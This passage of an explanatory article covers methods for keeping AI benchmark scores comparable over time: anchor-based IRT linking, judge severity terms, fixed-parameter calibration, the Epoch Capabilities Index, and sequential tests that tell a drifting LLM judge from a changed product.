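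Evaluators can limit the damage by using more anchors and a method that resists outliers, such as taking the median difference, which in the example is 0.5 with or without the leak. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) filters its anchors before linking and gives more weight to those with more responses. It also repeats the link for many plausible sets of item parameters, so that the uncertainty in the final scores includes uncertainty from the link. NAEP drops questions whose parameters have changed a lot. But if most anchors have become easier for the same reason, none of these methods can separate that change from a difference in scale, and a filter may discard the few anchors that were still sound.

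Linking scores this way relies on *invariance*. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, this means that when the model fits exactly, an item's estimated parameters should be the same whichever group answered it, apart from sampling error. The formula also assumes that an item's position, its neighbours and the time allowed make no difference. According to NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects*, the reading anomaly showed that they can matter too much for measuring small changes. Similarly, an anchor question inside a new prompt template or scaffold is not quite the same item.

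AI evaluators can also link tests through shared models instead of shared questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, so the same models connect all the subsets. Schools can rarely do this because few pupils could answer thousands of questions. Linking through models works only if evaluators can still run the models, or if they saved the models' answers and changed only the grading.

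### Adding a term for the judge's severity

When judges mark the answers, a harder judge has much the same effect as a harder question. Testing specialists handle strict human examiners by adding a severity term, u, for each judge:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b − u)))

P is now the probability that the judge passes the answer. With a = 1, a judge stricter by 0.5 lowers a 73% pass rate to 62%, but a 95% pass rate only to 92%.

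The two judges must mark some of the same answers. If the old judge marks only old models and the new judge marks only new ones, a rise in scores could come from either a more lenient judge or better models. The formula also assumes that each judge is equally severe towards every model, question and criterion.

In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a change of prompt altered a grader's severity by different amounts on different criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked about 1,500 chatbot answers from 0 to 1 on five criteria, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to choose the lower mark when undecided between two. Its average mark fell by 0.152 for helpfulness and 0.043 for complexity, but rose by 0.025 for verbosity. The average fall over the five criteria was 0.076. Adding that to every mark would leave helpfulness 0.076 too low and verbosity 0.101 too high.

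Evaluators can give each criterion its own severity term if both judges have marked enough of the same answers. That wouldn't help with a judge like Gemma 4. It became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a single conversion of the old scores failed.

### Fixed-parameter calibration

When researchers add a new set of questions, they can either recalibrate all the questions together or keep the old parameters fixed. Joint recalibration uses all the data but changes the ability estimates of models tested years earlier. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) adapts *fixed-parameter calibration*, a standard method in educational testing, to language models.

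The method first calibrates one dataset using the answers of a group of reference models, then chooses a spread of anchor questions. When another dataset arrives, the method estimates the parameters of its questions while holding the earlier anchors' parameters constant, and chooses new anchors from it. A new model answers only the anchors. From those answers, the method estimates the model's ability along several dimensions and predicts its accuracy on all the datasets, without re-running the older models.

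Habba and colleagues tested this with 395 models on the six datasets of the original Open LLM Leaderboard and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The table compares the predicted rankings with those from the full tests using Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

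| Method | Leaderboard, 25 anchors per dataset | Leaderboard, 100 | MMLU, 10 per subject | MMLU, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Joint recalibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Fixing the parameters is almost as accurate as recalibrating everything. The advantage over a random sample is clear with few anchors but shrinks quickly as more are added. On MMLU, it disappears by 25 anchors per subject, or about 1,400 questions in total.

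An average error of 2 to 3 points is too large to rank models with similar scores. The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 and became reliable at around 100. Many new or expensive benchmarks have results for fewer models than that.

The experiments added existing datasets in random order to imitate the passage of time, so they don't show what happens when anchors age. Fixed parameters could make the effects of ageing worse. If a hard anchor leaks, the method still treats it as hard and overestimates the ability of any model that has memorised the answer.

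### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For many benchmarks, only an overall score is published, so versions can't be linked question by question. The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

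Its formula has the same shape as the one for single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

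A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have benchmarks in common. A model tested only on old benchmarks and one tested only on new benchmarks can both get an index value, because other models' scores link the two sets. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

The index treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, so it doesn't assume that they are equally hard. Epoch AI also rescales version 1 scores so that solving every sound problem counts as 100%. It puts the error rate for Tier 4 at 40%, so it divides Tier 4 scores by 0.60. GPT-5.4 Pro's 37.5% becomes 62.5%, which is within the range of 44% to 73% calculated earlier for its unknown version 2 score.

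The rescaling assumes that models never gave the expected answer to a faulty problem. If GPT-5.4 Pro gave the expected answer to a fifth of the faulty problems, its accuracy on the sound ones would be (0.375 − 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 49%. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the version 2 score.

Epoch AI acknowledges that, because it fits everything jointly, a new result can shift the value of a model whose own scores haven't changed. Last year's chart of the index may therefore differ slightly from today's for the same models. Fixed-parameter calibration avoids these shifts.

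The index also includes instrument effects from its sources. Ho and colleagues note that external results often come from different scaffolds, and Epoch AI takes each model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort. If newer models tend to run in better scaffolds or with larger budgets, some of the resulting gain will appear in the index as model capability. Joint fitting can average out random differences between setups, but it can't remove a difference that favours newer models on most benchmarks.

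Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. The R² between predicted and actual scores (1 is a perfect fit) averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with several dimensions and found four, including agentic ability and scientific knowledge. On a single scale, changing which benchmarks the index includes can help one company's models and hurt another's.

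Index values estimated from a benchmark become less precise as scores approach the maximum. In a simplified model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2 of Tier 4, so that benchmark alone can't provide a precise index value for it.

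Bends in the trend can also be misleading. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, the method showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 from about April 2024, just below the factor of 2 that they counted as a detection. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

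### Telling a worse system from a changed judge

Linking works on completed tests, but many companies score their AI products continuously with an LLM judge. If the average score falls, the product may have gotten worse or the judge may have changed. Li's method distinguishes the two using anchor answers that people have already scored.

Before monitoring starts, evaluators set aside a collection of answers with human marks. During monitoring, they regularly pick one at random and send it to the current judge. The answer and its human mark never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's mark and the human's must come from the judge. Let y be the judge's mark and h the human's, both from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap to

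g = (y − h + 1) / 2

and compares it with q, the average of g when monitoring began.

The evidence builds up like winnings from a series of bets. It starts at 1. To test whether the judge has become stricter, the evaluators multiply it after each anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

where the stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the bets are fair. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below q and the evidence grows. Suppose that q is 0.50, the new judge's marks give a g of 0.44 every time, and λ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the evidence by 1.06, and it passes 100 after 80 anchors. Real gaps vary, so the evidence rises unevenly.

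Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if the bets are fair, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. There are ten such bets, one in each direction (stricter and more lenient) for each of the five criteria, so a threshold of 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. A z-test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate when evaluators run it once. Li says standard industry practice is to repeat the test on the most recent results whenever a new result arrives, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. On streams where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

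A second alarm, which Li calls the main process, monitors the product. A cheap judge marks every answer, a stronger judge marks a sample, and a similar betting method tests whether quality has fallen. A stricter judge can also set off this alarm, so Li combines the two alarms using a *guard window* of W answers.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | no change |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the main alarm, or up to W answers after it | judge |
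| Main alarm, with no anchor alarm by W answers after it | system |

A longer window allows more time to detect a changed judge with the anchors, but evaluators have to wait longer before they can conclude that the product has changed. If both the product and the judge have changed, the correct verdict under this rule is "judge". The product may still be worse, but evaluators should stop trusting the main alarm until they have checked the judge.

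A "system" verdict can reflect a change in the questions rather than the product, because Li's definition of system drift includes any change in the incoming items. If users begin to ask harder questions, the product's marks can fall while the anchors' marks stay steady, even though the product is the same. To isolate a capability change, evaluators would also need to have the product answer a fixed set of questions again.

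### Li's experiments

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings. Each run contained 1,200 answers, with any change introduced at answer 300, and Li repeated every condition 60 times. The main setup used 200 anchors and re-marked one after every five answers.

In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% for this change, probably because two of the 60 alarms went off before it. The method did not attribute the change to the system in any run, but its main alarm responds only to falling marks, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it.

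The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowers the marks and can set off the main alarm. The table shows how often the method wrongly identified the system as the cause. Each figure is out of 120 runs. Only the judge changed in 60 of them, and both the judge and the system changed in the other 60.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 | 5 |
| 150 answers | 18 | 1 |
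| 300 answers | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, Li's method gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. Li repeated the experiments with the same settings on TL;DR, a set of summaries with human ratings. The strict prompt lowered marks more there, so the anchors reacted sooner and all 120 verdicts were correct. Li's abstract reports this result as 240 out of 240, but the results table lists only 120 runs.

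The subtler change to Gemini 3.5 Flash was harder to detect on TL;DR. The anchors detected it in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other ten. The repeated z-test did almost as badly as before, with false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams.

Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. This table gives the share of runs in which the anchors detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Anchors | How often the judge re-marked one | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
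|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20 answers | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8 answers | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5 answers | 100% | 83% |

With one anchor every 20 answers, the judge re-marks 45 anchors after the change, compared with 180 in the main setup. Li increased the set size and the frequency together, so this table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Too few anchors can also produce wrong verdicts. Li simulated a much stricter judge by lowering its marks by 0.25, and left the system unchanged. On HelpSteer2, the main setup with a window of 50 never attributed the change to the system. With 50 anchors re-marked every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs, and in 58 of 60 on TL;DR, because the main alarm went off about 300 answers before the anchors showed the change. A company might withdraw a good product update as a result. Evaluators who make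 the main alarm more sensitive therefore need to re-mark anchors more often or use a longer window.

The method often missed real declines in quality. When only the system changed, it gave the right verdict in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In 17 of the 19 HelpSteer2 errors, it raised no alarm. The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge mark every answer.

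If a benchmark's answers are saved, evaluators can avoid most of this by having one judge re-grade everything. Li's method is more useful when new answers keep arriving and re-grading them all would be too slow or expensive.

### What anchors cannot show

Anchors reveal changes only in the kinds of answers they contain. If a judge becomes stricter on code by 0.25 and a tenth of the anchors contain code, the average gap shifts by 0.025, about a third of the largest shift that Gemini 3.5 Flash produced on any criterion. Li pooled the anchors across topics to detect general changes sooner, accepting that this makes a change in one topic harder to see. Anchors can also understate a general change, as they did when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge of research proposals.

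Scores on the old anchors also stay steady when an unchanged judge grades a new model's answers badly, as Omni-Judge probably did with Gemini 3 Pro's. To detect this, evaluators would have to add human-marked answers from each new model, while keeping the old anchors to continue the trend.

Anchor questions have a similar limitation. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates anchors on a panel of reference models and warns that they measure a model's ability poorly if it falls outside the panel's range. A model that answers every anchor correctly could be slightly or far more capable than the hardest one requires. The paper addresses this by generating new questions near the model's limit and placing them on the existing scale.

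Human marks also become outdated, for instance when people come to expect shorter answers. If a judge follows the new standard, its marks will then differ from the old human ones and set off the anchor alarm. The judge has changed, but replacing it would be a mistake. A pinned judge that still applies the old standard won't set off the alarm, even though its marks no longer match what people want.

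Li suggests having people re-mark the anchors from time to time. This changes the measure, so it needs an overlap like any other revision. If several people mark the same answers under both the old and new standards, evaluators can estimate how far the standard has moved. One person's re-marking isn't enough, given how much researchers' ratings of the same idea varied over about three weeks at Duke.

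Leaked anchor questions make new models look more capable, as in the linking example, while leaked human marks make the judge look more reliable. A judge trained on those marks can reproduce them even if it has changed how it marks everything else. HelpSteer2 is at risk because it was published for training models that score answers. Even private anchors reach the company that hosts the judge every time the judge marks them.

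Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing two groups of anchors. *GIM* puts its public and private questions on one ability scale to check for contamination, and a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. To check a judge, evaluators could reserve a set of human-marked answers and use it only once or twice a year. If the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks changes on the reserved answers but not on comparable regular anchors, the regular anchors have probably leaked.
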